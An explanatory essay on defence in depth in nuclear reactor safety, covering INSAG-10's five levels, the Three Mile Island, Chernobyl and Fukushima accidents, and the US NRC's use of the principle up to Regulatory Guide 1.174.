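# Defence in depth in nuclear reactor safety: the INSAG-10 levels and US regulatory practice

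## The barriers around reactor fuel and the five levels of INSAG-10

Defence in depth is the principle that a nuclear reactor's safety must never depend on a single safeguard. Engineers provide several layers of protection and make them as independent as possible, so that when one fails, the next still prevents or limits the harm. Some layers are equipment, such as emergency pumps or a containment building. Others are things people do, such as inspecting pipes, training operators and planning an evacuation. The standard international version has five levels, described most fully in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), which engineers usually cite by its series number, INSAG-10. The agency, known as the IAEA, is an intergovernmental body that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and publishes safety standards for it.

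### The hazard

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei in a chain reaction. The fragments, called fission products, stay in the fuel, and many of them are intensely radioactive. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons, but the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives this heat as roughly 7% of the earlier power level immediately after shutdown, falling to about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day, then declining much more slowly. A reactor that was running at 1000 megawatts still produces about 70 megawatts just after shutdown, enough to boil away about 30 kilograms of water every second. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel overheats and eventually melts.

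Plant staff and equipment must therefore always perform the three safety functions, whatever else has gone wrong: controlling the power, cooling the fuel and confining the radioactive material.

### Four barriers

In a water-cooled reactor at power, four physical barriers typically hold the fission products in. The first and innermost is the fuel matrix, the solid ceramic in which the fission products form. The second is the cladding, a sealed metal tube around the fuel. The third is the boundary of the reactor coolant system, which consists of the steel pressure vessel that houses the core and the pipes and other parts that hold the cooling water. The fourth and outermost is the containment, a structure that can withstand internal pressure and must meet a strict limit on leakage.

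The safety approach for France's first reactors centred on such barriers (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017, *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*). Analysts checked that each barrier would hold in normal operation and in accidents. According to INSAG-10, barriers alone are not enough because they include no means of protecting themselves. Cladding, for instance, holds fission products only while water cools it, and it has no way to keep the water flowing.

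Barriers also depend on one another. Veneau and colleagues, engineers at the French utility EDF, point out that besides acting as a barrier, the coolant boundary has the more important job of keeping cooling water around the fuel. When this boundary breaks, the cladding inside loses its cooling and the containment outside has to hold the escaping steam. An earthquake loads every barrier at once. Some barriers are also open part of the time, for example when staff refuel the reactor.

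The levels of defence address this weakness. Each level is a group of measures with one purpose, and most levels exist to keep the barriers intact. Barriers and levels are easy to confuse because both are numbered, but a single barrier can matter at several levels.

### From three levels to five

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of senior experts from industry, research, education and regulation, advises the IAEA's Director General. It published INSAG-10 in June 1996 under its chairman, Z. Domaratzki. The group's reports carry weight as expert opinion but are not binding. In a 1989 article, *Safety principles for nuclear power plants*, the IAEA stressed that an earlier INSAG report was not one of its official safety standards, because member states had not commented on it before publication. The five levels later gained more formal standing when the IAEA adopted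 them into its design requirements, which Yllera (2017) dates to 2000 in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*.

INSAG built on an earlier concept of defence in depth, which generally had three levels in the early years of nuclear power. The first was conservative design, which left a margin between expected conditions and those in which equipment would fail. The second was control systems, which dealt with abnormal operation before it led to an accident. The third was engineered safety features, such as emergency cooling, which handled design basis accidents. These are accidents that the designers postulated in advance and that the plant's safety systems must demonstrably control. The three levels did not cover severe accidents, which go beyond the design basis and badly damage the core.

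Research on severe accidents and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 changed that. Investigators found that in most cases a substantial time passes between the first fault and the point when core damage becomes unavoidable, and trained staff could use that time. Accident management, meaning action by plant staff with any available equipment, therefore became a level of its own, as did emergency planning for the surrounding population. According to Yllera, who worked in the IAEA's safety assessment section, INSAG first described the five levels in its 1988 report INSAG-3. INSAG-10 elaborated them and set out an objective and a means for each. The table follows that scheme and adds one device per level.

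| Level | Objective | Essential means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design; high quality in construction and operation | Coolant pipes of proven material with a margin of strength |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems; surveillance | A device that automatically limits reactor power |
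| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Engineered safety features; accident procedures | Emergency cooling pumps that start automatically |
| 4 | Control severe conditions: stop the accident's progress and limit its consequences | Complementary measures; accident management | A filtered vent that relieves pressure in the containment |
| 5 | Limit the radiological harm from a large release | Off-site emergency response | Radiation monitors that guide sheltering and evacuation |

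In the IAEA's *Implementation of Defence in Depth for Next Generation Light Water Reactors* (1997), Level 2 covers the faults that designers expect at some time in a plant's life, and Level 3 covers the accidents that they do not expect but must still prepare for.

Because so much depends on Level 3, its equipment has to meet demanding design rules. One is redundancy, which means having more units than the task needs, such as two pumps where one would do. Redundancy protects against the chance failure of one pump but does little against a common-cause failure, such as a flood that drowns both pumps or a manufacturing flaw that both share. Engineers guard against common-cause failures mainly through physical separation and diversity. Physical separation puts the pumps in different places, so that one fire or flood is less likely to reach both. Diversity means using different equipment for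 the same job, such as pumps with different designs and power sources, so that one flaw does not disable them all. INSAG-10 also calls for automation, at least in the first phase of an accident, so that safety does not depend on quick decisions by operators. Staff must be able to test the equipment, and manufacturers must qualify it for the conditions that an accident would create.

### The rules that join the levels

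INSAG gives priority to prevention, partly because engineers understand a plant best in its normal state and its performance generally deteriorates once it leaves that state. Measures that keep a plant in that state are therefore more effective, and easier to predict, than measures that try to limit an accident already under way.

The levels should also be independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make another more likely to fail. Suppose that three layers each fail once in 100 demands. If they are independent, all three fail together once in 100 × 100 × 100, or one million, demands. If a shared cause also disables all three once in 1000 demands, the combined failure rate rises to about one in 1000, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it. Reducing each layer's independent failure rate tenfold would then barely lower the combined rate.

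Having several independent levels also means that each component needs only moderate reliability, as INSAG-10 notes in its discussion of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents will happen from the failure rates of equipment and people. Engineers can measure the failure rate of a component that fails once in 100 demands. If they relied on a single safeguard that had to work 999,999 times in a million, they would have almost no failure data and would largely have to take its reliability on trust.

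Under two more rules, having one level does not justify neglecting another. All levels should normally be available when a plant is at power, and the presence of the others does not justify running without one. Accident management also "may not be used to excuse design deficiencies at prior levels," so designers cannot accept a weak emergency cooling system on the grounds that staff could bring in fire hoses. INSAG applied the same reasoning to the fifth level. The authorities still need off-site emergency plans even if engineers expect the first four levels to succeed, since dropping the plans would contradict defence in depth.

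Three prerequisites apply to every level:

- Conservatism means assuming the worse case when setting margins. It is strongest at the first three levels. At Levels 4 and 5, planners rely more on best estimates of what would actually happen.
- Quality assurance checks that the design is sound, that the builders followed it and that the operators maintain the plant accordingly.
- Safety culture is the set of habits and priorities that make an organisation give safety problems the attention they deserve.

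A weakness in these prerequisites can affect several levels at once. A company that tolerates poor maintenance will tend to tolerate it on the control systems, the emergency pumps and the accident equipment, so a bad safety culture can be a common cause of failure.

### A broken coolant pipe

A break in a reactor coolant pipe, one of INSAG-10's typical design basis accidents, shows how each level is supposed to take over from the one before it.

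Level 1 is meant to keep the pipe from breaking. Designers choose a proven material and make the pipe stronger than it needs to be, manufacturers test it, and operators keep pressure and temperature within limits. Level 2 matters only if one of these provisions has fallen short, perhaps because a weld has a flaw or corrosion has been faster than anyone assumed.

Level 2 measures are then meant to detect the damage while it is small. Inspectors may find a crack during a routine examination, or instruments may register a slight leak, and operators shut the reactor down for repair. The plant needs Level 3 if the inspectors miss the crack or the leak grows beyond what the normal systems can replace. A pipe can also break without warning, leaving little chance to intervene at Level 2.

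The broken pipe opens one barrier, the coolant boundary, while the fuel matrix and cladding inside it are still whole. The barriers therefore need not fail from the inside outwards. At Level 3, the protection system shuts down the chain reaction and starts the emergency pumps, which replace the lost water. The containment holds the steam. If this works, the core stays largely intact and the accident remains within the design basis. Emergency cooling fails only if every train, meaning a complete set of pumps, pipes and supplies, is lost. Independent faults in all the trains are improbable. A shared loss of electricity, or the same maintenance mistake on each pump, is a more plausible cause.

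Level 4 begins at that point. Staff try to restore a pump or bring water to the core by another route, and they may use equipment not intended for emergencies. If the core melts, they try to protect the containment by cooling it and by controlling the hydrogen, which forms when very hot cladding reacts with steam and can burn or explode. Level 5 becomes necessary if the containment breaks or leaks badly, or if radioactive material bypasses it. Local authorities then measure the radiation, tell people to shelter or leave, and restrict food from the affected area.

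### Where independence runs out

INSAG-10 acknowledges that some events do not fit this sequence. Fires, floods and earthquakes can both start an accident and disable the equipment needed to cope with it. Designers therefore build the plant to withstand such hazards and divide it into fire zones so that redundant trains do not burn together. These measures depend on a correct estimate of how severe the hazard can be. INSAG-10 cites a severe flood as an "extremely unlikely event" outside the original design of existing plants and leaves it to Level 4. That judgement seems more questionable since a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011.

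INSAG accepted that independent levels of defence may not be feasible against sudden failure of the reactor pressure vessel, which holds the core and the water around it. Designers instead combine several precautions: the choice of steel, extra safety margins, periodic inspection and careful siting. For newer reactors, the IAEA report of 1997 adds measures against embrittlement, the gradual loss of toughness that neutrons cause in steel. Designers can reduce the number of neutrons that reach the vessel wall and avoid welds in the part nearest the core. Nearly all of these precautions are preventive. They make the failure very unlikely but do not provide a second safeguard if it happens, so in this case a reactor's safety rests largely on a single component.

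People are another shared element, because they work at every level. INSAG was particularly concerned about errors of commission, in which an operator takes a wrong action rather than omitting a required one. There are too many possible wrong actions for analysts to list, and a single one can disable several safeguards at once. INSAG-10 also acknowledges that engineers had long studied shutdown conditions less systematically than full power, although some risk assessments found that the two contribute to core damage at the same order of magnitude. Those assessments also handle safety culture, software reliability and common-cause effects poorly, and these are the factors most likely to defeat several levels at once.

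### Current use

The five levels are still the starting point for new designs. After Fukushima, specialists redrew the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 but kept the same number of levels. INSAG-28, the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), is an addendum on small modular reactors, which are low-power reactors that manufacturers hope to build in factories and install singly or in groups. Many hold less radioactive material than a large plant and rely more on passive features, which remove heat without pumps, through natural processes such as convection. Some designers want to build them near cities to supply district heating, and hope for relaxed siting rules.

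INSAG says that all five levels still apply, but the measures at each may vary with the hazard. Regulators call this a graded approach. A very small reactor might justify much lighter measures at the higher levels. Level 4 is hard to define for some designs because it is based on the possibility of a core melting, which has no clear meaning in those designs. In many molten salt reactors, for example, the fuel is already liquid. INSAG wants Level 4 redefined for such designs, and it warned against any wording that lets designers think they can "eliminate" a level. Level 5 remains because it protects society and does not depend directly on the design.

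Reactors grouped on one site could fail together, because several modules may share a control room or a pool and one earthquake will reach them all. If a regulator sets emergency zones on the assumption that only one module fails, a common-cause failure of several could exceed what was planned for. INSAG therefore asks for analysis of the whole site.

INSAG-10 set a target for future plants of less than one severe core damage accident per 100,000 years of operation, with major releases at least ten times rarer, and cautioned that much smaller figures would be difficult to validate. Some small reactor designers now claim to do about ten times better on both counts. In response, the IAEA addendum stresses the uncertainty in such small probabilities. That seems right, because a figure that can't be checked against experience is a weak reason to reduce a layer of defence meant to cover what the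 analysts missed.

The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), a revision of Safety Reports Series No. 46, offers a method for checking whether each level of defence is complete at an existing plant. The method uses diagrams called objective trees. Each tree starts with a level of defence and its objective, then lists the safety functions that the level must maintain. It next shows the challenges to each function, the mechanisms that could produce each challenge and, at the bottom, the provisions that could block each mechanism. For example, one function is to prevent dangerous surges in the chain reaction. The unintended withdrawal of a control rod could cause such a surge. Provisions against this include monitoring the rod's position, limiting its speed and having a fast shutdown system. Reviewers work from the bottom up, comparing the listed provisions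 with what the plant has and judging whether each mechanism is adequately blocked.

The method also shows how much the levels overlap. It assigns 53 safety principles, mostly from the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), to the levels they support. Only nine belong to a single level, while 26 support all of Levels 1 to 4. The shared principles include staffing, maintenance and quality. Accordingly, the IAEA's 2024 guidance states that full independence between levels "cannot be achieved", and its design requirements mandate independence only as far as is practicable.

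A completed set of trees lists a plant's provisions but does not measure how safe the plant is. The method does not rank the provisions or estimate how well each one works, and it has no strict criterion for when a plant has enough of them. It also does not account for the drawbacks of adding more. Every new pump or procedure makes a plant more complicated to run and can introduce new ways for it to fail.

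## How the levels failed at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

The accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011) did the most to shape defence in depth. In each, several levels failed together from a common cause.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Feedwater pumps stopped | Design unstable at low power | Flood protection too low |
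| Level 2 | Relief valve stuck open | Poor instruments; unstable state went uncorrected | Flood cut control power and instruments |
| Level 3 | Pumps started; operators cut them back | Shutdown rods too slow, and at first harmful | Nearly all emergency power and cooling lost |
| Level 4 | Containment largely held | No full containment | Three cores melted; containments leaked |
| Level 5 | Small release; limited evacuation advice | Evacuation after 36 hours | Evacuation amid earthquake damage |
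| Shared cause | Mistaken picture of the plant | Known design faults left uncorrected | One flood |

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Steam generators remove heat from the reactor coolant, so the coolant warmed and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The plant behaved as designed until the relief valve failed to close.

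INSAG-10 lists power-operated relief valves among the Level 2 equipment, which corrects a fault before the reactor reaches its protection limits. The valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, which left a hole in the coolant boundary it was meant to protect and turned a routine fault into a loss-of-coolant accident. Emergency pumps started automatically, as Level 3 requires, but the operators cut them back within about five minutes because they believed the reactor had too much water.

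The operators at Three Mile Island thought the leaking valve had closed because a control-room light went out when the valve received the signal to close. The water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates coolant pressure, was misleadingly high because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into it. They had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, and no instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel. More than two hours passed before a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift had someone close a second valve behind the leaking one, and by then the top of the core was uncovered.

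About half the core melted at Three Mile Island. The reactor vessel held, and so did the containment, even when hydrogen burned inside it on the afternoon of the accident. Some radioactive gas escaped through other buildings, but the doses to the public were small. Two days later, the state governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a task force that May and published its conclusions in October as the *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979). The task force thought that the core had not melted substantially, and engineers learned that it had only when they examined it in the following years. The task force wrote that defence in depth rests on the premise that any level of prevention has limited effectiveness. Safety analysts had already considered the components that failed at Three Mile Island.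 The accident became severe because poorly understood plant behaviour, inadequate training and misleading instruments together led the operators to defeat the emergency cooling.

The task force concluded that further work on the accidents already in the design basis would bring diminishing returns, so the NRC should begin writing requirements to limit the consequences of a core melt, starting with filtered containment vents. It also concluded that the industry had concentrated on safe design at the expense of safe operation, although a good design "can be unsafe" if a badly trained organisation operates it.

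Most of the recommended changes concerned people. Plant owners were to analyse the tasks in each operating job, check training against those tasks and hold regular in-plant drills. Specialists in several disciplines, including human factors, were to review emergency procedures, which until then had not gone beyond the design basis. Every plant was to spend a year reviewing its control room and to gather in one place the few readings that define the reactor's safety. The NRC already required a technical adviser on each shift to help the crew diagnose unusual events.

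The task force also wanted a national system for collecting operating experience and sharing it with operators. In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency pumps. That reactor was at low power and was not damaged, but the crew at Three Mile Island never received a warning about the event.

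### Chernobyl

Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. Engineers wanted to find out whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could briefly power the cooling pumps during a blackout. The plant should have settled this before the unit entered service in 1983.

At a conference in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed the operators almost entirely, and INSAG found their account plausible. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, INSAG shifted much of the blame to the design after two Soviet commissions had produced fuller evidence.

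One fault in Chernobyl's reactor design, the RBMK, was that boiling could raise the power. In most water-cooled reactors, the power falls when the water boils away. In the RBMK, graphite sustained the chain reaction while the water absorbed some of the neutrons, so boiling could increase the power, which boiled more water. The effect was strongest when most control rods were out of the core. Operators had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods inserted, and a calculation after the accident put the figure that night at eight. INSAG thought the operators probably did not know this. The computer that calculated the number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per cycle. The operators also understood the limit as a way to balance power across the core, and nobody had told them that the reactor's stability depended on it.

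The emergency shutdown system at Chernobyl was also flawed. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each control rod, with water beneath it. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite displaced that water and briefly increased the reaction in the lower part of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go in completely.

The Chernobyl test began at 01:23:04, with the reactor at about 200 megawatts of heat. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms registered a rapid rise in power, which had passed 530 megawatts. Nine seconds after the button was pressed, instruments signalled a burst fuel channel. The shutdown needed twice that long, so it was too slow to stop the accident. INSAG judged that its first effect probably contributed decisively to the power surge, though nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

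The RBMK had no full containment to back up these levels. It had separate enclosures around different parts of the cooling system, and the one around the core could withstand the steam from only two fuel channels bursting at once. If more burst, the steam would lift the 2000-tonne cover plate, which would tear open all the remaining channels as it rose. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry account, at least 5% of the core escaped into the environment, and 30 people died from the explosion or from acute radiation sickness within weeks.

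Early accounts emphasised the protections that the operators had disabled. INSAG-7 corrects several points in these accounts. The chief engineer had authorised the staff to disconnect the emergency core cooling, and INSAG believed that this did not affect the accident. The shutdown signal for low water in the steam drums, which the operators had supposedly blocked, was still working. They did block the signal that would have shut the reactor down when both turbines stopped, but the procedures required this at low power, and leaving it active might only have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner. INSAG still criticised the staff severely for running the plant at half power for some 11 hours without emergency cooling, and for changing the test plan on the spot and going ahead at 200 megawatts when they could not reach the prescribed 700.

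The level 5 response was also late. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, recounts that the plant director's first report badly understated the radiation. The order to evacuate the neighbouring town of Pripyat came at 8 p.m. on 26 April, and 1125 buses reached the area at 4 a.m. the next day, according to *P.P. Volkov's Report to the Central Committee of Ukrainian Communist Party* (1986). The residents left that afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion. The World Nuclear Association counts about 5000 later thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal. Many of these patients had drunk milk containing radioactive iodine as children, which prompt food restrictions would have prevented.

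These failures were linked by how Soviet institutions had handled earlier warnings. An accident at a Leningrad RBMK in 1975 had exposed the reactor's instability, but officials attributed it to a manufacturing defect, and the Chernobyl staff never learned the real causes. In 1983 engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting the control rods could raise the power. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes but made none. The designers evidently knew what to do, because within a month and a half of the explosion they announced remedies that included adding absorbers, doubling the minimum number of inserted rods to 30 and fitting new stops that kept every rod partly in the core.

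This history explains why safety culture and regulation came to count as part of defence in depth. INSAG coined the term "safety culture" in its first report on Chernobyl. The organisations that neglected the warnings helped shape the design, the procedures, the training and the shutdown system, so their neglect weakened every level at once, and extra equipment would not have compensated for it. The remaining check would have been a regulator free of pressure to produce electricity, which the Soviet Union did not have. Its authorities had approved the RBMK although it broke many of their own design rules. INSAG-10 therefore treats the regulator's independent review of an operator's safety case as a contribution to defence in depth.

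### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut all six power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The three reactors then running shut down, the emergency diesel generators started and cooling began, so the plant had largely coped with the earthquake. The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later. TEPCO, the plant's owner, had prepared for a tsunami 5.7 metres high, but the water reached about 14 to 15 metres. The ground around the first four reactors was 10 metres above the sea.

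The flood wrecked the seawater pumps that carried heat away from the plant, then flowed into the buildings and submerged diesel generators and switchboards in the basements. Only one of the site's 13 diesel generators, an air-cooled one on higher ground beside Unit 6, kept supplying power. Two more air-cooled generators, at Units 2 and 4, survived but could not deliver electricity because their switchboards were flooded. At Units 1 and 2, the flood also disabled the batteries, cutting power to the instruments and valve controls.

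Unit 1 lost its cooling almost immediately. Pumps driven by the reactors' own steam kept Units 2 and 3 cool for between one and three days, but staff could not restore lasting cooling in time, and all three cores melted. Damage also spread between units. A hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the cables and hoses that workers were laying for the other units, and hydrogen from Unit 3 travelled through shared ventilation pipes and exploded in the Unit 4 building, even though Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor. Sharing power helped at Units 5 and 6, where workers ran a supply from Unit 6 to Unit 5 and both reactors survived.

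The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) assembled senior regulators to study the Fukushima accident. In *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), they concluded that the protective systems for the first four levels had "no independent effectiveness". The fifth level, off-site emergency response, was also impaired, because the earthquake and tsunami had damaged roads, communications and emergency facilities, and information from the plant was slow and unreliable. The evacuation itself did harm, as about 50 hospital patients and nursing-home residents died during or soon after hurried transfers.

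IAEA experts who visited Japan that spring found that the plant had too little defence in depth against tsunamis. The planners had relied mainly on historical earthquake records and recent Japanese tsunamis, according to GreenFacts, a site that summarises scientific reports. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami at the site could exceed 15 metres, but managers treated the figure as provisional and asked for more study. When the IAEA published its full report, its director general, Yukiya Amano, pointed to a widespread assumption in Japan that its plants were "so safe that an accident of this magnitude was simply unthinkable" (AFP, *Misguided safety assumptions were key factor in Fukushima*, 2015). The American task force had warned against this belief in 1979 and predicted that the effect of Three Mile Island on people's attitudes would fade with time.

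### Revised requirements

The NEA group kept the five levels but asked for them to be applied better. It said regulators should look for "cliff edges", where a slightly larger hazard makes protection fail suddenly, as when water tops a wall. They should examine whether each reactor on a shared site can cope on its own, and whether there would be enough staff and portable equipment if all the reactors were in trouble at once. They should also make sure that equipment for severe accidents does not depend on anything that could already have failed at the first three levels.

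The IAEA included similar requirements in SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1), its 2016 revision of the design requirements. Features for coping with melted fuel must be independent of the ordinary safety systems as far as practicable. The equipment that ultimately prevents a large release must have a margin to withstand natural hazards more severe than those assumed in the design. Each reactor must have its own safety systems, and designers must make it possible to connect portable equipment.

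The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association redefined Level 3 for new plants. Level 3a covers accidents that begin with a single fault, and Level 3b covers those in which several safeguards fail together but the core has not melted. Level 4 then covers only core melt. Some regulators put the 3b cases under Level 4, and others count six levels. Whichever numbering is used, designers must now analyse the joint failure of a whole safety system and provide a further means of cooling.

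In March 2012 the NRC ordered every operating US plant to prepare for a long loss of electrical power and of access to the normal heat sink. Plants were to rely first on installed equipment, then on portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally on supplies from elsewhere. The industry set up national depots in Memphis and Phoenix for the last stage. The NRC made these requirements permanent in 2019 in regulation 10 CFR 50.155.

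### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Portable equipment can improve safety more than another installed pump, as an illustrative calculation shows. If three safeguards again each fail once in 100 demands, and a shared cause defeats all three once in 1000, all three fail together about 1001 times per million demands. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same quality, exposed to the same cause, lowers the total only to about 1000. If the fourth instead fails once in ten demands but is kept where the shared cause cannot reach it, the total drops to about 100.

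*Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) illustrates redundancy with a ship. Four fairly reliable engines are less likely to leave it without power than one very reliable engine, and engines of different types are safer still. This holds only if the engines share nothing essential. Fukushima had both air-cooled and water-cooled generators, but two of the air-cooled ones could not supply power because the flood disabled their switchboards.

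The same test exposes a weakness in the American rule, which requires plants to protect the portable equipment against natural events as large as those the plant was originally designed to withstand. A flood larger than the designers expected could reach both the installed pumps and the portable ones. The off-site depots are less exposed, but their equipment takes time to arrive.

### The case against adding layers

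Some scholars of accidents think that extra layers can make a plant less safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small faults in complex, tightly connected systems combine in ways nobody foresees, and that safety devices add to the complexity. The Fermi reactor near Detroit is a standard example. In 1966 a zirconium plate that its designers had added late, as a safety measure, came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

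Scott Sagan, a political scientist, added in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that people who know others are also on guard may become less watchful, and that managers who feel better protected may run a system harder. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) that when one of several defences fails, the others usually prevent any visible effect, so nobody has to repair the failed one. He thought that under steady pressure to save money, the defences are likely to decay one after another until an ordinary mistake gets through them all.

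INSAG anticipated part of this in INSAG-10, which warns that staff must still trace incidents to their root causes, however many levels of defence a plant has. Staff should assess every event as a possible precursor, meaning a fault that could have caused an accident in other circumstances, and look especially for faults that could affect more than one level. Risk assessors can estimate how much closer to core damage each event brought the plant. INSAG also asked engineers to check that safety modifications do no harm, and wanted future reactors to be much simpler. It noted that some countries place a safety engineer alongside the operating crew during abnormal events to provide a second, different view of the situation.

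These measures are a good defence against Rasmussen's hidden faults, provided that somebody acts on what the investigators find. The record on that is poor. Events at Davis-Besse, Leningrad and Ignalina, and TEPCO's calculation, all gave warning years before the accidents, and at least at Ignalina and TEPCO the responsible engineers had understood the danger. Sagan's effects are harder to counter, because no one can inspect a plant for complacency as they would for a cracked weld. Vitázková and Cazzoli (2014), in *The Principle Of Defence-in-Depth In The Perspective Of Probabilistic Safety Analyses*, even asked whether some of the current levels might themselves be a cause for concern. But none of the three accidents justifies having fewer layers. The containment at Three Mile Island was an additional layer, and it limited the harm after the operators had defeated the emergency cooling.

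### How much three accidents can prove

A single accident can refute an assumption, and Fukushima showed that a site with 13 generators could lose nearly all of them at once. Three accidents, however, give only a rough estimate of the accident rate. Commercial reactors have had three severe accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 6,700 reactor-years. By the usual statistical methods, that count is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 2,300 and one in 32,000. Even this range depends on treating RBMKs and modern Western plants as equally prone to severe accidents, and on counting the three melted cores at Fukushima as one event.

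The past record is therefore clearly worse than one severe accident in 100,000 reactor-years, the target INSAG set for future plants. It cannot show whether newer reactors meet that target. A fleet of 400 reactors that met it would have a severe accident about once in 250 years, so several decades without one would not rule out a true rate a few times higher.

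## How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines and applies the principle

In the mid-1950s no US utility had yet run a large reactor, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated nuclear power until the NRC took over in 1975, could not calculate how often one would fail. In a 1956 letter to the Senate, it set out a strategy of layered protection in three steps: identify the accidents that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, make them very unlikely through design and operation, and rely on containment and distance from towns to protect the public if one happened anyway.

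### From lines of defence to design rules

The following year the AEC published WASH-740, a study of the possible consequences of a major reactor accident. The NRC's 2013 *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History* traces the earliest definition of the principle to that study. The AEC promised to require "multiple lines of defense", so that even if the core were destroyed, the reactor vessel and the building around it would both have to fail before the public was in danger.

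In 1967 Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, described three lines of defence to a congressional committee. The first and most important was high quality in design, construction and operation. The second was equipment that keeps a mishap from growing, such as backup shutdown devices and emergency cooling. The third was equipment that limits a release, such as the containment building and its water sprays. Beck used the phrase "defense-in-depth" more narrowly, for the series of barriers from the fuel to the containment, which he listed among several good design practices under the first line.

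The AEC turned these ideas into binding requirements in 1971 with the General Design Criteria, an appendix to its licensing rules. The criteria require a plant to have a containment, two independent systems that use different principles to control the chain reaction, and electric power from both on-site and off-site sources. Emergency cooling must also work after any one component fails, a requirement called the single failure criterion. In its introduction to the criteria, the AEC acknowledged that it had not yet worked out requirements for common-cause failures.

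A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama soon exposed that gap. On 22 March 1975 workers were using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the foam sealant caught fire. The fire damaged more than 1600 cables and disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems. Operators used pumps that were not part of those systems to keep the core covered with water.

In its 1976 report, an NRC review group applied defence in depth to fire. It said that plants should prevent fires, quickly detect and put out those that start, and arrange equipment so that a fire that keeps burning does not disable essential functions. The group wrote that none of these layers can be perfect, but that strengthening one can partly make up for weaknesses in the others, known or unknown. If so, someone has to decide how much of each layer is enough. The NRC put the three layers into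 its fire protection rules in 1980.

### How much depth is enough

The NRC had no agreed way to tell when a plant has enough defence in depth, partly because it had no agreed definition of the term. Drouin and colleagues reviewed the agency's documents back to the 1950s and found that it had not used or defined the term consistently. This did not surprise them, since each author had adapted the idea to the document at hand. In a 2013 history, NRC staff sorted the various statements under five headings: why defence in depth is needed, what it should achieve, what strategy to use, how to implement it, and how to tell when a plant has enough. They summarised common ground on the first four headings but not on the last.

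Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues, members and staff of the NRC's reactor safety advisory committee, named the two main positions in *On the Role of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informed Regulation* (1999). In the structuralist view, defence in depth consists of the layers that the regulations require. Designers ask what would happen if a given barrier failed and provide another, whatever the estimated risk. In the rationalist view, defence in depth consists of measures that make up for gaps in what analysts know. Regulators set numerical safety targets, use probabilistic risk assessment to check that the plant meets them, and then add layers where the results are uncertain.

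Structuralists can point out that a risk estimate omits whatever the analysts failed to think of. Suppose analysts estimate that a reactor of simple design would suffer core damage once in a million years, but there is one chance in 100 that they have overlooked something that makes the true rate once in 1000 years. The average rate over both possibilities is about 11 per million years, nearly all of it from the possible oversight. Refining the rest of the calculation would barely change that figure. A containment building would reduce the harm from many accidents that nobody had foreseen.

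History also supports the rationalist view. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full risk assessment of US reactors, found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that licensing had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident confirmed this four years later. The structuralist view also sets no limit on the number of layers, because one can always ask what would happen if the last barrier failed. One proposal that the NRC recorded would have limited the layers by requiring an "appropriate allocation" of risk reduction between preventing accidents and mitigating them, but regulators would still have had to decide what was appropriate.

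Sorensen and colleagues suggested a compromise in which regulators require the main layers, such as prevention and containment, and use risk calculations to decide how much protection to provide within each. This seems sensible because failure data are much better for single components than for whole accidents.

### One plant change under Regulatory Guide 1.174

The NRC already had a working compromise of this kind. Its 1995 policy on risk assessment called for calculations that support defence in depth, and it issued Regulatory Guide 1.174 to put the policy into practice. The guide covers plant owners' requests to change the terms on which the NRC licensed a plant. Under the five principles in the current version, Revision 3 of January 2018, a change must comply with the regulations or come with a request for an exemption, remain consistent with defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins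 and add only a small risk. The owner must also monitor its effects.

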